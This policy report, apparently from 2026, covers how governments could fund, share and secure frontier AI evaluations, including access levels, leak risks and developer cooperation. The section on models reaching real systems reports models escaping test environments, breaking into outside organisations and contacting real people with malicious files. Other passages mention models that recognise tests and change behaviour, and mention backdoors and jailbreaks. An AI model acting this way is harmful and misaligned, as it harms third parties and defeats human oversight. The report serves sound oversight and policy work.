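Writing good tests can also cost more than running them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder hacking benchmark, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws would cost at least twice as much as all of Epoch's attempts on the Erdős problems.

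National wealth doesn't determine which countries run the models either. In the records that Adan and colleagues compiled, Canada, like Kenya, ran no models in any of the Network's three joint exercises. The records do not show whether either country chose not to run them.

Money is therefore the main obstacle for only a fairly small group of institutes, those that have skilled staff and want to run long agent tests on models already on sale. Kenya's may be one of them. A pool would help more governments if they could spend part of each grant on annotators and test writers.

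### Who could pay

Suppose a modest pool served ten institutes, and each institute made two capped runs a year, at $20,400 per run, and one deeper study at the $220,000 that Epoch spent. The total would be about $2.6 million a year, roughly a quarter of the American centre's budget. If the institutes always tested the newest models and costs rose as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same programme would cost between $7.8 million and $47 million the following year. Donors should decide at the start whether they are promising a fixed sum or a fixed number of tests.

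Richer members of the Network could easily pay for the first year, and the results would be useful to them too. However, government budgets change, and a donor might lose interest after an election.

Developers could contribute queries for less than anyone else, since the list price presumably includes a profit, but they would be paying for tests of their own products. Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, has already used free credits from OpenAI to test models that included OpenAI's, in a study that several OpenAI employees co-wrote. The team published its results independently, but OpenAI could have ended the access at any time.

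A separate fund would put some distance between donors and testers. The Lacuna Fund has received money from the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian development agency. It requires the teams it supports to release their data and publish their results. An evaluation fund could take money from governments, foundations and developers and set similar requirements, with an exception for dangerous test material.

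Grants should last at least three years, with written renewal rules. No donor should be able to approve individual tests or withdraw money because of a finding. Institutes should be free to buy computing power from any provider. They should also share detailed records of their runs where safe because, as Hugging Face points out, companies, academics and auditors often pay separately for nearly identical tests.

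The fund would also need a rule for dividing the money. Every member could get a small allowance to spend as it liked, with larger grants available for following up worrying results. A panel would have to decide on the larger grants, and newcomers should have seats on it. Otherwise Kenya could run its fraud tests without asking anyone but would need the donors' permission to find out how serious a problem was.

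## Sharing test results without access to the model

Computing power is of little use to a government that has nobody to run tests. Most governments need test results, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network. An institute that already tests models could share its findings without transferring the model or moving any staff.

There is demand for shared test results. After UK AISI showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit security weaknesses, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Few of them could do such work themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that probably only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of frontier AI full-time. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation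 gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with institutes that test models. Even if every EU member state counts as covered, more than 150 countries have no such institute.

Sharing results takes little work because the test has already been run. If preparing a version of each evaluation for other governments takes one person a week, which is a guess, the roughly 40 evaluations that the American centre had completed by May 2026 would take one person 40 weeks. Removing dangerous details from thousands of transcripts would take much longer.

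### Four levels of sharing

An institute could share anything from a paragraph on its website to the full record of a test. It could also let other governments ask for tests of their own.

| What the recipient gets | What it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A published summary | Whether the finding agrees with other published tests | How the institute reached the finding |
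| A confidential report | Whether the method and number of attempts support the conclusion | The scoring of individual answers |
| Transcripts and scores | Whether the institute scored each answer sensibly | The choice of tasks, and that no runs are missing |
| Answers to its own questions or test tasks | Whether the model has a problem that the institute had not looked for | That the institute ran the tasks as asked and reported every result |

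Published summaries often leave out what a buyer most needs to know. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had at one point published detailed evaluations of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and misuse them, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable. A ministry could learn from these results that it shouldn't rely on any model's safeguards, but not which model was the most vulnerable.

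A confidential report could name the model and describe its weaknesses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute published by the country's industry department (ISED), sets out who should see what. The public would get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, could get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and developers could get the detail they need to repair a weakness. The post names the Network's members as suitable recipients of findings about jailbreaks. This design is mainly meant to help governments outside the Network, but they would presumably have to earn that trust first.

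Transcripts let a recipient apply knowledge that the tester lacks. Kenyan officials, for example, could reread the Kiswahili answers and flag harmful ones that a judge model had accepted. They could also see whether the tested model had refused a dangerous request or misunderstood it, which a score alone may not reveal.

The right to submit questions or tasks is even more useful to a government with a particular decision to make. According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A health ministry is well placed to supply all three. It could send 200 questions about malaria treatment and say in advance what error rate would stop it from buying the model. The host would need to limit such requests, and the ministry should provide people to mark the answers.

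### When recipients get the results

The value of a test result depends as much on when it is shared as on how detailed it is. At their first meeting, in 2024, the Network's members promised to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed what "as appropriate" should mean for the two institutes that then had the best access to models.

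Thurnherr proposes that the institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute by default, because a leak would do little harm. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods and, once a model was released, the results of its pre-deployment evaluations. They would not normally give the Network those results before release, because a leak could help a competitor or a hostile state, and a company that lost trust in an institute might stop cooperating with it. Thurnherr allows that they might still share such results with close allies. Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia could provide a channel for this. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the two institutes plan to share information on emerging capabilities, risks and harms.

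Under this scheme, most governments would not get the results that could help them prepare for a release. A sensible compromise would be to send them a confidential report on the day of release. They would have no time to prepare beforehand, but a bank regulator, for example, could still act that week instead of waiting months for results that might never be published.

Thurnherr noted that the British and American institutes could lose their information advantage. When Britain lost its access in autumn 2026, UK AISI itself would have had to rely on American results, so it has a selfish reason to support generous sharing rules.

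### What makes someone else's result usable

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British and American institutes don't use standard methods. This is also a problem for a government that receives only the test results, because if one institute calls a model safe and another calls it dangerous, the government can't tell whether they disagree about the model or gave it different tests.

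The Network has begun to address this. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty in their reports, and consider how a model performs across languages and cultures. These commitments are fairly general. The US account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), calls the consensus "preliminary" and adds that the American centre will keep advocating US interests in the discussions.

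In July the Network (NAAIMES) followed this with a practical guide for outside evaluators, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). A foreign government would also need much of the information the Network asks evaluators to record.

The record should first describe the testers' access to the model, stating its version, the company that served it, and whether its safeguards were on. A government that didn't know whether they were on could overestimate the risk from a model that is fairly well protected, or underestimate the risk from one whose safeguards happened to hold during the test.

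Evaluators should also use the same scoring rules for every model they compare, but elicitation may require different prompts for each model. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and get different scores from the same model, so the recipient needs to know how much effort each institute put into elicitation.

The number of tasks in a test set can also mislead. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the set to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final measurement. An institute that followed this with 500 tasks would base its reported score on only 100 to 150 of them, and its report should give that smaller number.

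The July guidance has no step for evaluators based on the February point about languages, but ISED does ask them to describe the languages in their test sets. Most recipients need that detail because a clean result in English may not hold in Telugu.

The guidance also covers only automated tests that use existing test sets. It leaves out agent tests, red teaming of safeguards and human uplift studies, which are the tests most relevant to hacking and weapons. It also leaves out how to interpret results, which a recipient with no evaluators would find hardest. According to AISI, members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

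In February the Network listed five open questions, including what information evaluators should share. The others concerned the use of risk models, what to prioritise, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems. Canada, France and Singapore have since published their own answers to three of the five, but these are not agreed rules. The July guidance adds the question of whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice, which matters to poorer institutes.

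### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an institute asks a model for help with fraud 100 times, and the model refuses every time. The institute reports that the model "passed". The model could still help with about 3% of such requests.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is plausible at 95% confidence. For 100 attempts, that rate is 2.95%. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

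| Attempts, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If a model gave harmful answers to 3% of requests of this kind, a million requests would produce 30,000 harmful answers. That rate would also offer little protection against a determined criminal, who would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 tries.

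Real tests have found similar rates. The tests that Raconteur describes produced 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. That figure averages many models and methods of attack, but a model that failed at that rate would show no failures in a test of 20 attempts about half the time.

How the institute chose and scored its 100 attempts also affects what the result shows. If it spread them evenly over ten languages, it made only ten attempts in each, and the failure rate in any one language could be as high as 26%. If it sent the same prompt 100 times, it learned about that prompt but not much about fraud in general. If it used a judge model that detects only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3% to about 3.7%.

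The same caution applies to imperfect results. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If a second model scored 87, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A recipient could make these calculations knowing only how many attempts the institute made, how many failed, and how they were divided among prompts and languages. None of these numbers would reveal a test question or a trade secret, so even a published summary should include them.

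### Accepting another country's result

Some proposals go beyond sharing to mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, called on major economies to lead the way by recognising each other's results and certifications in high-risk uses of AI.

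The World Internet Conference's later report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more cautious. It recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing together, and only gradually explore recognition. Its assessment of 24 countries supports going slowly, because most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation. Many might therefore struggle to judge the quality of a partner's tests.

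Governments could begin by recognising each other's measurements without adopting each other's judgments about whether the results are acceptable. If Britain found that a model gave the wrong malaria dose in 2% of cases, Kenya could accept that figure and decide for itself whether it was tolerable in a clinic without a doctor. Recognition should also apply to only one version of a model and lapse when the developer makes a major update. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that a one-time certificate fails for systems that keep changing.

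Secret rules are a harder problem. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House previewed its unpublished testing framework only to selected companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking it to publish the text. One of the two lead signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). Outsiders can't easily check this claim while the criteria are secret. But if it is right, other governments would not know which criteria a model had failed when Washington held it back, or what had changed when Washington let it through, so they could not sensibly treat American clearance as a test result.

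Confidentiality clauses in a testing contract can bar an institute from sharing its findings even when it is willing to. The worst time to ask for permission is after an awkward result, so the contract should list in advance which facts the institute may share, with which governments, and when. Developers would probably accept sharing the version, settings and number of attempts more readily than full transcripts. Recipients would have to make promises too, because their own freedom-of-information laws could force them to publish a report they had received in confidence.

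### Sending the same data to every member

The monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works much like this. About 300 stations and laboratories around the world monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for signs of nuclear explosions. The stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which gives all member states access to the raw data and its own analysis, whether or not they host a station. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, members had a first estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours.

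The treaty leaves it to member states, not the data centre, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test, so a government can analyse the same readings and reach a different conclusion. The organisation also offers software and training to states that want to do their own analysis but lack the experts.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Members have still funded and used its monitoring system for decades. Governments that want to pool AI test results could likewise start before they agree on a treaty.

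In an AI version, each institute would file a standard record of every evaluation it was free to share. The record would list the model's version, the access the testers had, the number of attempts and failures, and the languages they used. All participating governments would receive it at the same time and draw their own conclusions. It would be easiest to start with tests of models already on the market.

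Seismic stations can detect an explosion without the cooperation of the country responsible, but an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Several stations usually record the same explosion, so analysts can spot a faulty reading. Often only one or two institutes will have tested a new model, which makes a faulty result harder to spot. Some AI transcripts, unlike seismic readings, could also cause harm if shared.

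### Trusting testers that a government did not choose

However much data it receives, a government in this system depends on foreign officials whose priorities it cannot set and which may change. UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A government that relied on Britain for evidence about bias or bad medical advice could stop receiving it. The institute also needs developers' goodwill to keep its access, which gives it a reason to assess them leniently. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, but disclosure doesn't remove that incentive.

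Supporters can correctly reply that most governments would otherwise have no results at all. But that isn't enough to justify sharing results without access, because a ministry that reads "passed" may buy a model it might have been careful about if it had no information.

Governments that receive only test results can still check some of them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* credits Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, with spreading the capacity to evaluate models even where governments don't share authority. Once a model is on sale, a recipient could run a sample of the same tasks and compare scores. A small university team could do this for question-and-answer tests, but not for tests that required the model's safeguards to be turned off.

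A recipient that submits its own tasks could also ask the institute to run them on an open-weight model, then run them on that model itself. If the scores roughly matched, the recipient would have good evidence that the institute can run the tasks properly. The match would be weaker evidence of honesty, since an institute that wanted to protect a developer could report the open model's scores accurately and alter those of the developer's model.

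Neither check would detect a finding that the institute never mentioned. Preregistration, which UK AISI already uses and NAAIMES treats as best practice, could help. An institute could send recipients a dated list of its planned tests, using code names for the models, and later report each one as shared, withheld or never run. Recipients would not know what a withheld result contained, but they would know it existed and could ask about it.

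## How much security risk each design adds

Institutes often withhold findings because they fear leaks, and developers are wary of new testers for the same reason. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers restricting access on security grounds, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. On this view, each added government is another place from which a model, a trade secret or a dangerous finding can leak.

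Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, are more optimistic. They accept that outsiders with enough access could leak secrets, but they think this is unlikely. They think the risk depends on how the developer provides access, and that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce it.

Made-up numbers can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each test site has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* sites is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for ten sites and 18% for twenty. If better controls cut each site's risk to 0.1%, the chance for twenty sites falls to about 2%, only about twice the risk of one site with ordinary protection. Nobody has published real rates, and this calculation treats all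 leaks as equally bad, which they aren't.

### A leaked copy and a leaked login

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Anyone could then keep a copy, and Meta could not recall it.

In April 2026, a few people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials. They found the model using details from a data breach at another company, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They did not use it for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*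 (2026), and Anthropic saw no sign that the intrusion had spread beyond the contractor.

Both leaks came through outsiders whom the developer had approved, which supports the cautious side. But the reports on Mythos describe people using the model, not copying it, and a developer can stop that use by shutting off the login. That supports Charnock and colleagues, because the form of access determined how much damage the leak could do.

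### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each of which also covers how much the company tells testers and how long they get.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers. The access can also include the model's written-out reasoning, along with the switchable safeguards and the version without refusal training that Britain's institute asks for. A tester can find obvious dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards this way. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

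Grey-box access also lets testers see some of the model's internals and fine-tune the model, which can bring out capabilities that ordinary questions miss. Testers may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Suppose a model begins its answer to a forbidden question with a particular helpful phrase once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it, while one who can look up the log-probabilities for that phrase can calculate its likelihood almost at once. However, testers can also use log-probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

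White-box access lets testers view and change the model's internal signals and train it towards their own goals. On open models, researchers have used it to find harmful behaviour that questioning the model had not revealed. It also gives a thief the best chance of reconstructing parts of the model. The developer can avoid handing over a copy by keeping the parameters on its own servers and letting testers send commands through an interface. But outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026, so it is unknown how well that protection works in practice.

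Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer grey-box access today without much added risk. They may be right about the risk to trade secrets, but their access levels measure how far a tester can see inside the model, which is a poor guide to how much harm a leak could do. A criminal would probably find black-box access to a version that never refuses more useful than a table of log-probabilities.

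Testers also want deeper access than they used to. At a May 2026 event described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants said querying a model through an interface was no longer enough, partly because some models recognise tests and change their behaviour. They also wanted more institutions from outside the West to take part. Doing both would give more people access to more sensitive material.

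### The Royal United Services Institute's framework

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

They identify seven risks:

- Someone steals a working copy of the model.
- Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
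- Someone secretly alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Someone gets past the safeguards.
- Sensitive material gets out by accident.
- An attacker obtains a tester's login.
- A tester's access stays open after the work ends.

Any of these could help someone use the model to cause real harm, which Hurel and colleagues call weaponisation. They then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without it. Some of their ratings are:

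| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| The servers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

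Overall, Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They consider asking it questions and seeing test results the least risky, although they still rate the risk of accidental exposure from test results as high. These ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative, not counts of actual leaks.

Most of the safeguards they suggest are standard in computer security. Logins should expire automatically and require a physical key. The developer should log each session, limit evaluators to what their task requires, and let them work on the most sensitive material only in an environment from which they can't export data. It should check an evaluator's security before granting access. Contracts should require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data when they finish.

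The developer would have to build the technical controls, while both sides would share responsibility for most of the procedures and contract terms. The developer might build the controls once and use them for every government. If each government insisted on its own arrangement, the cost and the chance of a mistake would rise with each government that joined.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on what each level of access means. They also want common rules for granting, monitoring and ending access, and a way to share information about security incidents so that they can correct the ratings.

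The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators, so it doesn't show how risky it would be to involve more governments. Expiring logins work equally well for civil servants and contractors, but contracts give developers less protection against foreign governments, which are much harder to sue than companies.

Hurel and colleagues also list state-sponsored groups among the main threats for nearly every deliberate attack they describe. A ministry might want to test a model for medical errors while the same country's intelligence service wants to copy the model, and the law in some countries may oblige the ministry's staff to help. A developer can use logins and session logs to see what a tester did, but not to find out whom the tester will report to.

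### One unreleased model in five designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and prepares a version that doesn't refuse requests for testers to use. The design determines how much leaves the developer's control.

| Design | What leaves the developer's control | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing team | Logins to the version without refusals, transcripts and findings, all at one new site | The team's staff, their home governments, or someone who steals a login |
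| Regional hub | Nothing before release under current proposals; with early access, the same as for a pooled team | The hub's staff, its member governments, or an intruder |
| Secondment | What the visitor learns at an institute that already has access | The visitor, or a home government that puts pressure on them |
| Shared compute: credits | Nothing before release | Nobody, as far as the unreleased model is concerned |
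| Shared compute: remote facility | Checked outputs, plus a full copy of the model if someone else runs the facility | The facility's operator, or someone who breaks into it |
| Sharing results | Findings and perhaps transcripts | Officials who receive them, or anyone who gets hold of their files |

If ten governments would otherwise each get their own access, a pooled team reduces the number of sites from ten to one, although it looks risky because it brings together employees of many states. The reduction depends on the team working in one building. If members connected from their own capitals, the developer would again have ten sites to worry about.

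A hub's first leaks would probably be of its own findings. If it found a reliable way to get a public model to help with fraud in Kiswahili, that method would be dangerous until the developer fixed the model. The hub's evaluators would have to tell the developer first, and member governments would need to accept a short delay. If the hub later gained early access, it would have the same material as a pooled team but probably less experience protecting it.

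Secondment adds no new site to secure and, if the secondee fills an existing post, may not add another person with access. The host can vet the secondee, log their sessions and close their account on the last day, but they will still remember what they learned. Details of one model lose value as newer models replace it, but a good method for getting past safeguards may keep working on later models.

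The remote facility needs the most care because it is the only design that might place a full copy of the model outside the developer's control. The remote testers would see very little, but a theft of the model from the facility could be as permanent as the LLaMA leak. A safer version would keep the model on the developer's servers and run the tests there. An independent reviewer would then matter more, because the developer would be running the tests on its own product.

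Sharing results exposes the least about the model but may involve the most people. If 150 governments each let three officials read a confidential report, it would have 450 readers. Having that many readers matters little if the report gives only the number of attempts and failures, but a great deal if it includes working instructions for bypassing a safeguard or reaches a competitor before release.

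Developers already face the risk that insiders will steal their secrets, and involving governments adds to it. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A developer with thousands of staff trusts many people who could do serious damage. A few vetted evaluators would add little to that number, though a foreign state may have more influence over its evaluators than a competitor has over the developer's staff.

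### Models that reach real systems during tests

Even if a new test site leaks nothing, the model under test may attack computers outside it. Models did this several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems (Fortune, 2026). The models were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had got into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments.

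Britain's AISI also had an incident. It ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that they included contacting real people with malicious files. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

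AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at their best, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything. It had also set up some of the prompts incorrectly and had no system designed to monitor the evaluation live. The incident began on Saturday 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour.

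On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for stricter containment. They want new frontier models to start out air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. Until that body exists, they want everyone who develops or tests models capable of hacking to adopt high-grade containment immediately (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and release (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

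Others see less need for a new body. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. The signatories partly agree with LeCun, and call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" in their letter, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

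A new institute would probably find containment harder than OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did, because they have some of the most experienced testers in the world. It could avoid their mistakes if poor engineering caused them, but it would need to block outside connections by default, replace the real internet with a simulated one where a test needs websites, and have someone watching who can stop a run. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays, and some small institutes might have only that many people in total.

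Containment changes how the designs compare. Secondment and sharing results create no new test sites, while a pooled team creates one and regional hubs create one per region. Computing credits could create a test site at every institute that receives them. These institutes would test public models, so they couldn't leak an unreleased one, but a public model can still attack a real company if a tester gives it hacking tools and an open connection. The filters on a closed model should reduce this risk, but an institute testing an open-weight model would have to supply its own filters.

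A compute pool could deal with much of the problem by offering a ready-made isolated environment along with the credits. Institutes would have to run hacking agents in that environment, but could use ordinary cloud services for question-and-answer tests, which don't need to give the model tools.

An air gap would also limit how governments could take part before release, because testers in ten capitals couldn't log in to a model with no outside connection. They would have to travel to it or send their tasks for someone on site to run. This favours secondment, a pooled team in one building, or a facility on the developer's premises.

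### Which designs look safest

Sharing results adds the least risk, if institutes send ordinary findings on the day of release and hold back bypass methods until the developer has fixed the problem. Secondment adds the next least, because the visitor works under the host's existing controls. A remote facility run by the developer might be just as safe, but no one has yet shown that one can handle frontier models. Credits are safe for question-and-answer tests but considerably less safe for tests of hacking agents, unless the credits come with isolation.

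A pooled team adds more risk than any of these, but less than giving each of its members separate access. Regional hubs add little risk as long as they test public models with ordinary questions. If they had early access to models, they would probably become the riskiest design, because each region would need its own secure site and several governments would expect to see each hub's findings.

This ranking rests on a few incidents and a lot of judgement, so new evidence could change it. One leak from a ministry that had received confidential results would be a strong reason to share less before release. A public register of incidents could show whether most leaks start with governments, contractors or developers' own staff. If governments were rarely the source, the case for keeping them out would be much weaker.

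Developers could also test the claim that engineering makes deeper access safe. A developer could offer white-box access through an interface and pay skilled outside teams to try to steal the model. If several teams failed, a pooled evaluation team might not need to work in one building.

Containment is easier to check, and a new institute could be tested on it before receiving any unreleased model. An organiser would give the institute a harmless agent programmed to try to contact an outside server, and start the test on a Saturday. The institute would pass if the agent never reached the server and staff noticed the attempt within an hour.

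## Whether developers and their home governments would agree

An institute could pass every security check and still not receive a model. Outside the EU, the developer of a closed model decides whether a foreign government may test it before release, and the developer's home government can block the test even if the developer agrees.

Refusals are hard to count. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government does not give a running commentary on testing. Most public evidence of refusals therefore comes from disputes that reached the press.

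### What developers gain and what they fear

In autumn 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also said that public reports from independent assessors would show people how companies manage risks, and that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

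These are good reasons for developers to accept outside testing, but the tester doesn't have to be a foreign government. The four evaluators can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, which is more than UK AISI said it asked for in 2024. A government that wants to test models alongside them has to offer something they lack.

Britain has something to offer developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its institute employs people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and this should reassure a company worried about its secrets. The US government can offer more. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that giving Washington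 early access can help a developer win government contracts and keep competitors out. Kenya and Malaysia can't offer developers as much.

Developers have been less open about their fears. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the September dispute over British testing, so any account of their reluctance relies partly on what others have said and partly on inference.

Delay is the easiest fear to quantify. Suppose ten governments each want two weeks with a new model. If they test one after another, the release slips by 20 weeks. The AI Security Institute found that, on hacking tasks, recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the delay could use up most or all of a developer's lead over open-weight models. If all ten governments test at once, the delay falls to two weeks, but the developer has to support ten teams simultaneously.

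Overlapping requests also leave each company to negotiate its own terms. RUSI thinks this weakens the companies, because a government can press them one at a time. It thinks a shared standard for access would make that pressure easier to resist. A pooled team would help only if its members stopped making separate requests.

Leaks worry developers for commercial reasons as well as security ones. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points to distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. He expects developers to respond by checking their customers more strictly. An institute that sends a model hundreds of thousands of questions could look much like such a competitor.

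Developers' concern about liability is harder to document. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer's lawyers might reasonably fear that a foreign institute's report would be used in a later lawsuit. They have a similar reason to be wary of regulators, and RUSI says companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An institute without enforcement powers may get more cooperation, but it can do less when a developer stops cooperating.

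### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that the White House then blocked a plan to raise the number to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power.

Britain's institute did get to test Mythos. Narayan said its researchers had found it the most capable model for hacking they had ever evaluated, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. But on 5 May, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and warned members, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". Singapore lacked this access even though it belongs to the Network and its institute was competent enough to run the prompts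 for the language exercise.

In early June, an executive order then set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before any other partner. Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI links the order to a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 three days before the order, cut off access for everyone to avoid the problems of complying customer by customer.

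The order was binding, and RUSI quotes its text, so the evidence for this episode doesn't depend on anonymous officials. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report.

The restrictions were temporary. Minval Politika reports that Anthropic kept its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. UK AISI later published findings about how Mythos 5 behaved as an agent. It is less clear why Washington relented. Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are, which may have given both sides an acceptable way to end the restrictions.

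### The September request and what followed

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. It was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but the suspicion came from an unnamed government source and is unconfirmed. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said OpenAI had just let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

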